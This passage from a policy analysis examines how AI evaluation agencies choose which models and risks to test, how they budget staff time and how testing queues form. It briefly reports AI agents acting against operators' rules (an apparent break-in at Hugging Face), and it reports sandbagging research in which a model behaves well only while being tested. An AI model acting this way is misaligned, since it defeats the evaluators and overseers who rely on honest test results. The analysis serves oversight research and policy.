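Screening and standard tests leave 356 staff-weeks, enough for two deep studies. If the number of models rose by a third, to 40, and the same share needed a standard test, screening would take 400 staff-weeks and 13 standard tests would take 520. The remaining 136 would be too few for even one deep study, so the agency would know less about the most dangerous models despite having tested more models overall.

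Better automation would help, but less than one might expect from its effect on computing costs. Halving the staff time for screening would free 150 staff-weeks, enough for one more deep study. But if standard tests then took 40 percent longer because safeguards were harder to break, they would need another 160 staff-weeks, more than the time saved.

The annual total also doesn't show when the work has to be done. A standard test of 40 staff-weeks needs 20 full-time staff if the agency has to finish it in two weeks. At 60 percent of their time, the 40 evaluators are equivalent to 24 full-time staff, so if two models were released in the same fortnight, one developer would have to wait.

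Checking for false negatives would draw on the same staff time. In the original example, 20 of the 30 models get no test beyond screening. Suppose two of those 20 have a dangerous capability that screening missed and a standard test would find. If the agency gave up one deep study, it could give standard tests to five of the 20, picked at random, and would have about a 45 percent chance of finding at least one of the two. Testing all 20 would find both but would take 800 staff-weeks, more than twice what the agency has left after its planned screening and standard tests.

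## How agencies decide which models to examine

An agency with enough staff to screen 30 models a year has to choose which ones. Governments now use six criteria, often in combination: training compute, expected capability, measured danger, the developer's consent, the developer's revenue, and alerts or incidents. Some take almost no staff time to apply because they require only a calculation or a company's accounts. Measured danger takes much more because staff have to test a model to find out whether it qualifies for further testing.

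### Training compute

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds 10²⁵. According to the German article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a model starts to count as general-purpose at 10²³ operations, unless it is specialised for a task such as weather forecasting.

Developers can estimate the number before training starts. For a standard language model, it is roughly

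C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵. The Austrian regulator RTR reached the same figure, nearly four times the EU line.

The compute threshold takes little of the AI Office's time at first because providers calculate their own models' training compute. Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. Staff have to read these arguments and may also have to check the calculations, since companies don't publish exact compute figures for most closed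 models.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic-risk model, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. An annex to the Act lists criteria such as the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. The annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Autonomy, access to tools and the ease of removing safeguards can also matter, as Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* explains. Designation takes far more work than applying the compute presumption, because staff have to collect evidence for each decision, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

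Compute is an imperfect guide to how dangerous a model is. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* points out that an efficient model below the threshold can have more dangerous capabilities than an inefficient one just above it. Training a model above the threshold also becomes cheaper. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million. At half that rental price, they would cost $7 million and more developers could afford them. Unless the Commission changes the threshold, which the Act allows, its staff will probably have to supervise more and more models, while better training methods let some dangerous ones stay below it.

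The AI Office may also learn that a large model exists before it has a clear right to examine it. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research and development before they reach the market. The OpenAI models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in internal testing. According to the article, whether the Act's duties apply to such models is open to interpretation.

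### Expected capability

In its first year, AISI concentrated on systems that were likely to match or surpass the best existing models in general-purpose capability. It used training compute as one clue, because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. AISI's rule compares models with each other and has no fixed threshold, so the standard rises whenever a better model appears.

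This keeps the workload fairly steady however cheap computing becomes. Staff would examine the seven or eight new leading models a year estimated earlier, plus any close rivals. Selecting them takes little staff time, but staff need to hear about models before release, and AISI depends on developers to tell it.

Like AISI's trigger for standard tests, the rule can miss a dangerous model that is less capable than the leading ones. For example, an open-weight model that only matches last year's best closed model at cyber attacks might not qualify, but it could do more harm because anyone could remove its safeguards.

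AISI acknowledged in 2024 that its approach could miss risky systems, and said it wanted a more robust way to identify models with worrying jumps in capability. Its staff periodically ran automated tests on sets of publicly available systems to establish baselines for comparison. These tests could also reveal an unexpectedly capable smaller model, but only if it was in the set.

### Measured danger

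Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, selects models by testing only for cyber risk. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to develop a classified cyber benchmark and set the threshold for a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models meet it after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser.

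A participating developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The government also helps choose the "trusted partners" that receive the model next, such as operators of critical infrastructure. An earlier draft of the executive order allowed 90 days of access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order explicitly creates no mandatory licence.

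Testing for a dangerous capability is more direct than inferring it from compute, but it takes more work. Suppose developers submit 30 models, the benchmark takes two staff-weeks per model, and five models pass the threshold. The agencies would spend 60 staff-weeks on selection, 50 of them on models that did not qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear what resources the benchmarking will have.

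The number of submissions could also grow. In August 2026, a senior NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). This would reduce the risk of overlooking a model but require much more screening.

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help somebody make a biological weapon would not qualify a model. The Congressional Research Service warns of further gaps if major developers decline to take part or the agencies define covered models too narrowly. The agencies may well have chosen a narrow definition. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only top-tier US products and exempt cheaper AI software.

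Outsiders can't check how agencies choose which models to examine, because the White House finished its framework in August without publishing it. The government has classified the benchmarks and thresholds but not the framework itself, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, but open-source developers were largely left out, which Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, presents as a benefit to the big companies. In mid-October, the public still didn't know the range of models covered, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*.

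The Federation of American Scientists has a different objection, that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside body with the relevant expertise can catch mistakes. This would remain a problem even if the White House published the framework. The officials the director must consult could catch some mistakes, but they belong to the same administration and the order gives them no veto. An understaffed agency could also raise its threshold until it had enough people to examine the models still covered. There is no evidence that the NSA has done this, but outsiders probably wouldn't find out under the present arrangement.

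Some secrecy is reasonable, since a public cyber benchmark would help developers train their models to the test and might suggest methods to attackers. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) proposes keeping the detailed tests classified while publishing a simple screen based on compute or capability. US export controls already use published limits, such as processor speed, so companies know whether the rules apply to them. A public screen would also save staff time, because developers far below the threshold would have no reason to ask for a determination.

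### The developer's consent

For most closed models, an agency without the legal power to require access can examine only what a developer agrees to provide. CAISI's predecessor made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. In May 2026, CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It also renegotiated the earlier partnerships to fit the Trump administration's AI policy. Experts from other parts of government may join the evaluations, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

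Consent saves staff the work of finding models and arguing over access, though they still have to negotiate each agreement. But a developer that expects a bad result has a reason to stay out. Even a willing group of large companies leaves gaps. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* lists Meta and Nvidia among the other US companies developing frontier models, and neither is one of the five.

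The same article argues that developers' consent has been voluntary in name only since the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026. If so, fewer large developers will refuse testing, but a small firm unknown to officials would feel much less of this pressure.

Agencies can examine open-weight models without the developer's consent. CAISI assessed several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, after their release. It also assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2. CAISI would not have received these models through the US framework. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework takes closed models that companies submit voluntarily and places no restriction on open models after release.

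The centre appears to have chosen DeepSeek partly for competitive reasons. In a letter to the White House, US Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote that the centre's assessments compared leading Chinese models with American ones and exposed security flaws, so that businesses could avoid unsafe products. That is a sensible reason to test a famous Chinese model, but it wouldn't lead evaluators to test a little-known open model with a more dangerous capability.

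An agency that tests a model after release also can't delay the release or ask the developer to strengthen safeguards first. It can warn the public, but by November 2026 the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). An unpublished assessment can still help the government protect its own systems, but it doesn't help a company decide whether to install the model.

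### The developer's revenue

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, puts its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to use the same revenue figure. These laws determine which companies must publish a safety framework and give the state information about their risks. This affects whose models officials know most about, although neither law selects models for government testing.

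A revenue threshold is easy to check against a company's accounts. It also spares small firms the cost of lawyers and compliance staff, and for a company that sells access to its models, revenue roughly indicates how many people use them. But revenue doesn't measure what a model can do. A laboratory that has raised $3 billion from investors but sells nothing would fall below the threshold, and the developer of a free open-weight model with millions of users might too.

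For the compute half of the test, California adds the operations used in retraining to the original total, according to 虎嗅网, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by training a model in stages. Illinois' law covers development as well as deployment and, like some other state rules, relies partly on outside audits. But the main disclosure duties in these laws apply when a company deploys a model, so less information is available about models it uses only internally.

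### Alerts and incidents

An agency can also wait for a warning. The EU's scientific panel has 60 independent experts and held its first meeting before enforcement began in August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a systemic-risk model. The alert must state the facts and the reasons for the suspicion. If the model is below the compute threshold, the Commission would probably have to designate it as a systemic-risk model before the AI Office could evaluate it.

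The Commission has also opened channels for complaints and for reports from whistleblowers and companies that build products on other firms' models. These can reveal problems that compute figures don't show. An employee may have seen a worrying test result, or a customer may have found that the safeguards don't work. But staff have to sort the serious reports from the rest, which is hard to schedule because nobody knows how many reports will arrive.

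A provider's conduct can also attract an agency's attention. Christoph notes that companies that haven't signed the EU's Code of Practice can expect more requests for information. Some of the first requests, in August 2026, went to companies that had skipped the AI Office's informal dialogues, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Choosing targets this way gives companies a reason to cooperate, but a failure to cooperate is weak evidence of danger, since a firm may have ignored the office simply because it has no compliance staff.

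On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in the US published voluntary practices for handling AI incidents. They advise developers to notify the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices concern "control incidents", in which AI agents take significant actions without instruction and in breach of their operator's rules or safeguards. They also cover near-misses. The definition fits the break-in at Hugging Face but not a case where a model helps someone with a weapon on request, because the model is then following an instruction.

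However "incident" is defined, an agency that relies on incidents can identify a dangerous model only after something has gone wrong. An expert can alert the agency earlier but needs some evidence, and there may be little available for a closed model before its release.

### A small biology model under all six rules

A hypothetical firm with $20 million in annual revenue trains a general-purpose model with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens, including a very large collection of biology papers. Training takes 9 × 10²³ operations and costs about $1.25 million at the chip prices assumed earlier. The model is well behind the leaders at most tasks, but in biology it is good enough to help an amateur get past mistakes that would otherwise stop a dangerous experiment. The firm keeps the model closed and sells access in Europe and the US.

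| Rule | How it applies to the model | Does it lead to an examination? |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (EU) | Less than a tenth of the 10²⁵ line | No, unless the Commission designates the model |
| Expected capability (AISI) | Far behind the best models overall | No, unless AISI happens to include it in a baseline run |
| Measured danger (Executive Order 14409) | The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities | No |
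| Consent (CAISSI) | Biosecurity is part of CAISSI's work, but the firm has no agreement | Only if the firm offers access and the centre has time |
| Revenue (California) | Below both $500 million and 10²⁶ operations | No |
| Alerts (EU) | An expert, employee or customer could report it | Possibly, once somebody notices |

None of the six rules selects this model automatically. The EU's alert system is the most likely to catch it, since it doesn't depend on the firm's size or consent, or on the cost of training, and the AI Office could follow an alert with a compulsory evaluation. But somebody would first have to discover what the model can do in biology, probably after the firm had begun selling it. If the firm had released the weights instead, AISI or CAISI could test the model without the firm's permission, but withdrawing it would no longer remove the danger.

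A large company's new leading model would probably exceed the compute and revenue thresholds, meet AISI's test and come from a developer with a US agreement. If it were also strong at hacking, it would pass the NSA's threshold. Agencies in three jurisdictions might then examine the same model, while none of them looked at the small firm's model.

This concentration is partly justified, because new dangerous capabilities are most likely to appear first in the leading models. Testing less advanced models would also take a lot of staff time. Suppose the agency with 40 evaluators from the earlier example ran a biology screen on another 100 models, and each screen took 2.5 staff-weeks, a quarter of the time for full screening. These screens would take 250 of the 356 staff-weeks that the agency had left after its planned screening and standard tests. The remaining 106 would not be enough for one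 deep study of a leading model, whereas the full 356 would have been enough for two.

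## How agencies decide which risks to test for

Agencies make much of their choice about which risks to test for when they recruit specialists, before a model arrives. An agency that hires three cyber specialists and no biologist has largely settled which risks it can examine for the next year.

### AISI's criteria

In 2024, AISI said it had concentrated on the risks with the greatest potential for harm, on areas where government has special expertise, such as national security, and on work that wouldn't duplicate efforts elsewhere. It called this a general heuristic and gave the criteria no weights or scores.

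Government expertise matters most for weapons, where judging a model's danger depends on secret information that universities and most companies lack.

Duplication is harder to define. Developers already test their own models for cyber and biological risks, so AISI repeats some of their work. AISI argues that an independent body can verify companies' claims without a conflict of interest. That is a good reason to repeat the most important tests, but it doesn't settle how many to repeat, or whether AISI should test for a risk that another independent body already tests for well.

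AISI later revised its criteria in *Our Research Agenda*, published on 6 May 2025, according to techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). The agenda still gives priority to severe harm, national security and work that suits a government body, and it adds risks that the most advanced AI capabilities particularly worsen. Under this new criterion, a harm that older models can cause just as easily would get less attention, even if it is common.

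Neither version mentions how much staff time a test takes. Likelihood appears only indirectly, in a remark that the list of risks may change with evidence on their severity and prevalence. A very severe but extremely unlikely harm could therefore meet all the criteria, and so could a harm that would take half the institute's staff a year to test for.

### What each list leaves out

AISI's agenda has six risk areas: cyber misuse, dual-use science (research that can be used for good or harm), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. CAISI's remit is narrower. NIST directs the centre towards "demonstrable risks" and gives only cyber, biological and chemical threats as examples. The remit also covers backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems.

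The EU's list of risks comes from the Code of Practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the Code requires providers to always assess four risks and to look for others that their model may pose.

| Risk | AISI | CAISSI | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Not named | Not named | Yes |
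| Loss of human control over AI | Yes | Not named | Yes |
| Manipulation | Yes | Only foreign influence through adversaries' systems | Yes |
| Other crime, such as fraud | Yes | Not named | Left to providers |
| Wider social and economic harm | Yes | Not named | Left to providers |
| Discrimination and other rights | Not named | Not named | Left to providers |

The most serious omission from the risks listed in CAISI's remit is loss of control. The centre could still test for it, because the listed risks are only examples, and NIST has helped write practices for incidents in which AI agents act without instruction. But the word "demonstrable" favours harms already shown to be possible, so staff would find it harder to justify spending a month looking for an unknown problem.

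AISI's list is the broadest but leaves out discrimination. The omission fits AISI's criteria, since discrimination by AI doesn't require an advanced model and is rarely a matter of national security. The agenda gives no details of the work on dual-use science, so AISI may test for nuclear risks without saying so.

The Code's list applies to providers, but it also affects what the AI Office examines. The European Commission says its enforcement for companies that have signed the Code will focus on whether they follow it. Staff can easily check whether a provider has assessed the four compulsory risks, but they will find it much harder to notice a fifth that the provider should have identified. The provider, in turn, has little reason to search hard for a risk that it would then have to reduce.

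Risks that appear on more than one list can differ in scope. The Code treats manipulation as harmful when it targets large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. AISI's work on human influence also covers the one-sided emotional bonds that individual users form with chatbots. A model that made many lonely people dependent on it, without any campaign to change their beliefs, would fall within AISI's list but perhaps not the Code's.

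The lists also go out of date. In 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) added societal resilience to its activities and began exploring ways to combat child sexual abuse material made with AI. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) warned that risks were now emerging earlier, during AI development. An agency that tests a finished model shortly before release can miss these risks. Politics can also change priorities. AFP reported that the British government named cyber and biological threats when it promised AISI more money in October.

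### What older regulators learned from ranking risks

Regulators of food, pollution and banks had to choose between risks long before AI agencies did. Environmental agencies, for example, can often inspect only a fraction of the sites they regulate (Braza and Krafve, *Risk-Based Targeting of Environmental Inspections*, 2013). Many regulators responded with risk-based regulation, which means concentrating staff on the largest expected harms instead of enforcing every rule equally.

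*Really responsive risk-based regulation* (Black and Baldwin, 2010) describes the usual steps. A regulator decides what it wants to protect and how much risk it will tolerate. It then scores each firm or activity, roughly by multiplying the likelihood of harm by its impact, and assigns staff according to the scores. Some regulators use only high, medium and low, while the UK's former Financial Services Authority had 15 categories. Canada's banking regulator also asked its supervisors to record whether each risk was rising or falling. Doing the same for AI would be useful because capabilities change quickly.

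Scores are most reliable when the harm is common. Britain's workplace safety regulator can count how often people slip or trip in different industries and see whether the number changes after it alters its inspections. Evaluators have no comparable record of AI-assisted biological attacks, so any probability they assign is a judgement, however precise it looks. Such judgements can also be biased. When some regulators reviewed old assessments, they found their supervisors had overestimated the quality of firms' risk controls by about 30 percent. Evaluators could make the same mistake about a developer's safeguards.

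Ranking risks also means neglecting those ranked lowest. Black and Baldwin wrote in *When risk-based regulation aims low* (2012) that "low risk" means "low priority", and that a regulator has to justify giving some risks little attention. According to the paper's first part, low-risk firms and activities tend to make up most of what a regulator oversees, and their combined harm can be large. Black and Baldwin give the example of a rail regulator that concentrates on crashes with many deaths, although common minor accidents together kill as many people or more.

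Fraud could be the equivalent for AI. One model's help with scams would rank far below help with a biological weapon, but criminals can use many models, and the losses add up. Some harms may not show up in tests of a single model. AISI's agenda mentions unstable markets caused by many AI agents interacting, which could happen even if each agent behaved acceptably on its own.

When a low-ranked risk causes harm, people blame the regulator for ignoring it. The public expects protection from every risk, and a published ranking shows which ones officials decided to leave alone. Black and Baldwin found that some regulators had presented risk scoring to their staff as a defence against such criticism. But where senior managers didn't fully accept that mistakes would happen, staff protected themselves by considering political danger as well as the scores.

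The financial crisis of 2007–2009 badly damaged the reputation of risk-based regulation in Britain. Regulators there had relied on a model of risk in which banks made the system safer by spreading their loans among many investors, when in fact the danger was becoming more concentrated. But banks in Australia and Canada, whose regulators also had well-developed risk-based systems, fared far better. The crisis is therefore better evidence against relying too much on one model of risk than against ranking risks.

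### A rule for ranking tests

Working on the highest risk isn't always the best use of staff time. Black and Baldwin compare two imaginary companies, Millco and Scatterco. Millco poses 80 units of risk, and £5,000 of enforcement would cut this to 20. Scatterco poses 90 units, but it is disorganised and spread over many sites, so the same money would cut its risk only to 70. A regulator that chose Scatterco because it poses the larger risk would reduce risk by 20 units instead of 60.

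The same reasoning gives a simple rule for evaluations:

priority = (P × S × D) ÷ W

P is the probability that the model has a serious problem, S is the severity of the harm, D is the probability that finding the problem would change somebody's decision, and W is the number of staff-weeks the test takes. For example, the developer might delay a release, or a government might warn hospitals. The figures below are illustrative, and the severity scale is arbitrary.

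| Test | P | S | D | W | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leading model, for cyber attacks | 0.3 | 100 | 0.5 | 10 | 1.5 |
| A small firm's model, for biology | 0.05 | 200 | 0.6 | 3 | 2 |
| An open-weight model already released, for cyber attacks | 0.1 | 100 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.25 |

On likelihood times severity alone, the leading model would rank first with 30, and the other two would tie at 10. The small firm's model moves to the top mainly because its test is short. The open-weight model falls to the bottom because nobody can withdraw it, so a bad result would probably change little.

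A modest change in the estimates could reverse this order. If the probability of a serious problem in the biology model were 0.025 instead of 0.05, the biology test's priority would halve to 1, below the cyber test's 1.5. The two tests tie at a probability of 0.0375. Evaluators who have never tested the model can't reliably tell 0.05 from 0.0375, so they shouldn't treat the difference between priorities of 2 and 1.5 as meaningful.

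Probabilities can also change while staff are preparing a test. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a simulated company network called "Zero Energy", its hardest cyber test. Two OpenAI models then completed it, and GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI said the test "was solved the first time we used it". The network had no human defenders and the models had no safeguards, so the result doesn't show how likely a real attack is to succeed. But if AISI had estimated a probability when it began work on the test, the estimate would probably have been too low by the end.

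Companies could help agencies forecast when models will reach dangerous levels of capability. A taskforce of companies that signed the EU's Code, chaired by the AI Office, has discussed how to make these forecasts. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that one option was to combine the companies' estimates into an industry-wide forecast. This would save the AI Office work, but a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny would have a reason to predict a later date.

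The value of D can be just as uncertain. A test of a released open-weight model might change decisions about something other than that model. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the cyber capabilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Governments can use the gap to estimate how long they have to fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model able to exploit them. If this use raised D from 0.1 to 0.6, the open-weight test would score 1.5, the same as the cyber test of the leading model.

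Including D in the score also creates a bad incentive. If the leading developer became known for ignoring test results, D for its model might fall from 0.5 to 0.1 and its priority from 1.5 to 0.3. The developer would then face less testing because it had behaved badly. Black and Baldwin raise this problem with firms that resist regulation, and recommend assessing a firm's likely response separately from the risk it poses. An agency could do this by showing P × S and D in separate columns, so officials would see when they were passing over a dangerous model only because its developer was uncooperative.

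Ranking tests by their value per staff-week can also mislead when each test takes a large block of staff time. Suppose the agency has only ten staff-weeks left. If it followed the ranking, it would test the biology model, have too little time left for the cyber test, and test the open-weight model instead. Those two tests are worth 6 and 1 before dividing by staff time, for a total of 7. The cyber test alone is worth 15 and would use all ten staff-weeks. The agency should therefore compare whole sets of tests that fit its available time.

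In the short term, each team can limit its ranking to the tests its own members can do. Comparing cyber tests with biology tests is more useful when the agency is deciding whom to hire next.

No oversight body is known to publish scores of this kind. AISI says its work is too sensitive for it to publish all its methods and research objectives, so it may have scores that outsiders haven't seen. An agency might also keep its scores private because it fears blame, though there is no evidence that this is AISI's reason.

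### Random and exploratory checks

An agency that always follows its ranking may never discover that the ranking is wrong. If nobody has found a problem with a model, the agency rates a problem as unlikely and so doesn't look for one. Black and Baldwin describe a related danger, "model myopia," in which officials become attached to risk indicators based on the past and stop noticing anything the indicators don't cover.

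The Hampton Review, a 2005 British government review of inspections, supported risk-based regulation but recommended that regulators always include "a small element of random inspection". Random inspections let regulators check how they rank firms by risk. If inspectors keep finding serious problems at low-ranked firms, the ranking is wrong.

In the earlier example, the agency with 40 evaluators had 56 staff-weeks left after its planned work. That is enough for 18 random checks at three staff-weeks each, with each check testing one model for one risk. Suppose 100 such combinations rank too low for a planned test, and five of them involve a serious problem. If a check always detects a problem that is present, 18 checks have about a 64 percent chance of finding at least one. The agency would have about a 36 percent chance of finding none, so one year without findings would be weak evidence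 that its ranking was sound.

Choosing a model at random and giving it the usual tests can only reveal a known risk in an unexpected place. Black and Baldwin point out that inspectors also have to depart from their normal framework to find new kinds of risk. One suitable method is what AISI calls goal-based probing, in which an expert gives the model a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and explores how far it can get. AISI also uses open-ended probing by teams of cyber and AI specialists.

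Planned tests can also reveal unexpected behaviour. During Zero Energy, the two OpenAI models carried out original, experimental security research without human direction, which AISI had not seen before. Recording only whether the models passed would not have revealed this. So agencies may do better to spend some of their exploration time studying surprising results from planned tests instead of starting new tests.

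Random checks also make testing less predictable. Research on inspections gives some reason to value unpredictability, though none of it concerns AI. *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* presents an economic model and starts from the intuition that surprise works best when the people being inspected can hide what they are doing. A developer that knew an agency tested only for cyber and biological risks could strengthen its safeguards in those areas and neglect the rest.

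The evidence on targeting firms by their past record is more mixed. In a model by the economist Winston Harrington, a regulator puts firms into two groups with different inspection rates and fines, and moves them between groups according to whether inspectors have found violations. A firm in the lenient group may obey the rules even though inspections are rare, because it wants to stay there. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested this in a laboratory experiment and found that compliance changed less sharply than the model predicted. An agency that tested developers with poor records more often might therefore influence their behaviour less than it hoped. The effect could be weaker still for AISI and CAISI, which can't fine anyone.

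An AI model's behaviour may also depend on whether a test is predictable. AISI's agenda includes research on sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in a test than it could or behaves well only while being tested. In one scenario, the model misbehaves only when it has evidence that the date for pre-deployment testing has passed. Another test before release could easily miss this, but a test at a random time after release, in conditions that look like ordinary use, would have a better chance of catching it.

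Agencies can do only a limited amount to surprise a developer before release, because the developer has to supply the model and knows that testing is coming. They can still keep secret some of the risks they plan to test for. After release, they can test open-weight models and the public versions of closed models without warning, though for closed models this would mainly check the safeguards.

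## How testing queues form, and how they affect large and small developers

Even after an agency has decided which models and risks to test, its evaluators may still be busy when the next model arrives. If the developer has to wait for the test before releasing the model, models queue and releases are delayed. If it doesn't have to wait, the agency has only until the release date, so it shortens the test or skips it. Delay reduces the developer's sales and keeps customers from a product that may be safe. Shallow testing doesn't hurt the developer at first, but it leaves the public with a risk that nobody independent has measured.

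AISI, CAISI and the AI Office mostly work under the second arrangement. AISI and CAISI test by agreement, the US framework limits early access to 30 days, and the AI Act doesn't make providers wait for an AI Office test before selling a model. No public waiting list is known at any of the three. This is only weak evidence that they are keeping up, since developers can release models without waiting and agencies have little reason to publicize a backlog. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos, but it was waiting for access to the model, not for available evaluators.

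### How waiting time depends on utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a team's available working time that incoming work would fill. If λ models arrive each week and a test takes s weeks on average, utilisation is

ρ = λ × s.

A testing team that is busy 80 percent of the time has enough time for all its work, but most models will still have to wait. Two models may arrive in the same week, or one test may run long, and the team can't use idle time from earlier in the year to catch up.

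Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average wait in a simple case. One team tests one model at a time in order of arrival, and models arrive at random, independently of each other. Then

mean wait = s × ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2,

where c is the standard deviation of test lengths divided by their mean. If every test takes the same time, c is 0. A common assumption sets c to 1, which means that many tests are short and a few run very long.

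Suppose one team does the testing (c = 1), a test takes four weeks on average, and 0.2 models arrive each week, or about ten a year. Utilisation is then 80 percent, and the mean wait before testing begins is 4 × 0.8/0.2 = 16 weeks. The wait rises steeply as utilisation approaches 100 percent.

| Models a year | Utilisation | Mean wait before the test |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 50% | 4 weeks |
| 9.1 | 70% | 9 weeks |
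| 10.4 | 80% | 16 weeks |
| 11.7 | 90% | 36 weeks |
| 12.4 | 95% | 76 weeks |

Increasing the number of models from 10.4 to 12.4 a year makes the wait almost five times as long. These waits are long-run averages, and the longest would take years to build up. If demand reaches 100 percent of testing capacity or more, there is no stable average, and the queue keeps growing until somebody adds staff, shortens the tests or turns models away.

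Because waits rise steeply with utilisation, they also fall steeply when an agency works faster. If the average test took 3.2 weeks instead of four, a reduction of a fifth, utilisation would fall to 64 percent and the wait would fall by nearly two-thirds, to 5.7 weeks. This is the best argument for automating transcript review and report drafting, even where each saving looks small.

Uneven test lengths also make the wait longer. If every test took exactly the four-week average, the wait would be only eight weeks. If nine tests in ten took two weeks and the tenth took 22, the average would still be four weeks, but the wait would rise to 26. A few in-depth studies can therefore delay many quick tests when the same people do both.

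Models probably arrive for testing more bunched together than they would at random. Developers may rush out a model after a rival's launch, and legal deadlines also concentrate the work. Under the AI Act, models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally must comply by 2 August 2027, according to WSGR Data Advisor. The AI Office may therefore receive documents for many older models at about the same time, while it is still training the staff it hopes to recruit that year.

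An agency that wants short waits has to accept some spare capacity. If a second team of the same size shared the queue, the mean wait in the example would fall from 16 weeks to less than one, but each team would have no model to test 60 percent of the time. Evaluators can spend that time on research and new tests, provided they can put this work aside when a model arrives, but a finance ministry might see the spare capacity as wasteful.

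### What priority for large developers does

Now suppose that three-quarters of the models, 0.15 a week, come from large developers and the agency always tests these first. It finishes any test it has begun, and all tests still take four weeks on average. A model that arrives has to wait for the rest of the current test, if there is one. Averaged over busy and idle times, this takes R = ρ × s = 3.2 weeks when c is 1. The waits are then

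large developers: R/(1 − ρ_L) = 3.2/0.4 = 8 weeks

small developers: R/[(1 − ρ_L)(1 − ρ)] = 3.2/(0.4 × 0.2) = 40 weeks,

where ρ_L is the utilisation from large developers' models alone, here 60 percent.

Small developers wait five times as long because large developers' models are tested first, including those that arrive while the small developers are waiting. The average wait across all models is still 16 weeks. Priority adds no testing capacity here, so the eight weeks that each large developer saves come entirely from longer waits for small ones.

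Epoch AI estimates that a leading model keeps its lead for about seven weeks, so even the favoured developers would lose their usual time in front. Large companies would have a strong reason to oppose compulsory testing on these terms, or to pay for more evaluators. A small firm with enough money for nine months might not survive the wait.

### When release doesn't wait

The same team can leave many models untested if release dates are fixed. In the simplest version, it tests a model only if it is free when the model arrives. The share of models that miss out is then

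ρ/(1 + ρ) = 0.8/1.8 = 44 percent,

or between four and five models a year. Here ρ is the utilisation there would be if the team accepted every model. The team actually spends only 44 percent of its time on tests, because it turns away everything that comes while it is busy. A manager who looked at timesheets might conclude that it was overstaffed.

Shorter tests let evaluators cover more models. If each test took two weeks, 29 percent of models would go untested, and if each took one week, 17 percent would. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what evaluators would have found in the time they gave up. If they would have spent it on elicitation, cutting it makes a model look safer than it is, and the developer can still tell customers that a government tested it.

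Priority for large developers could take the form of dropping a small firm's test whenever a large developer's model arrives. The effects on the two groups then look like this:

| Arrangement | Large developers | Small developers |
|---|---|---|
| Release waits, tests in order of arrival | 16-week wait | 16-week wait |
| Release waits, large developers first | 8-week wait | 40-week wait |
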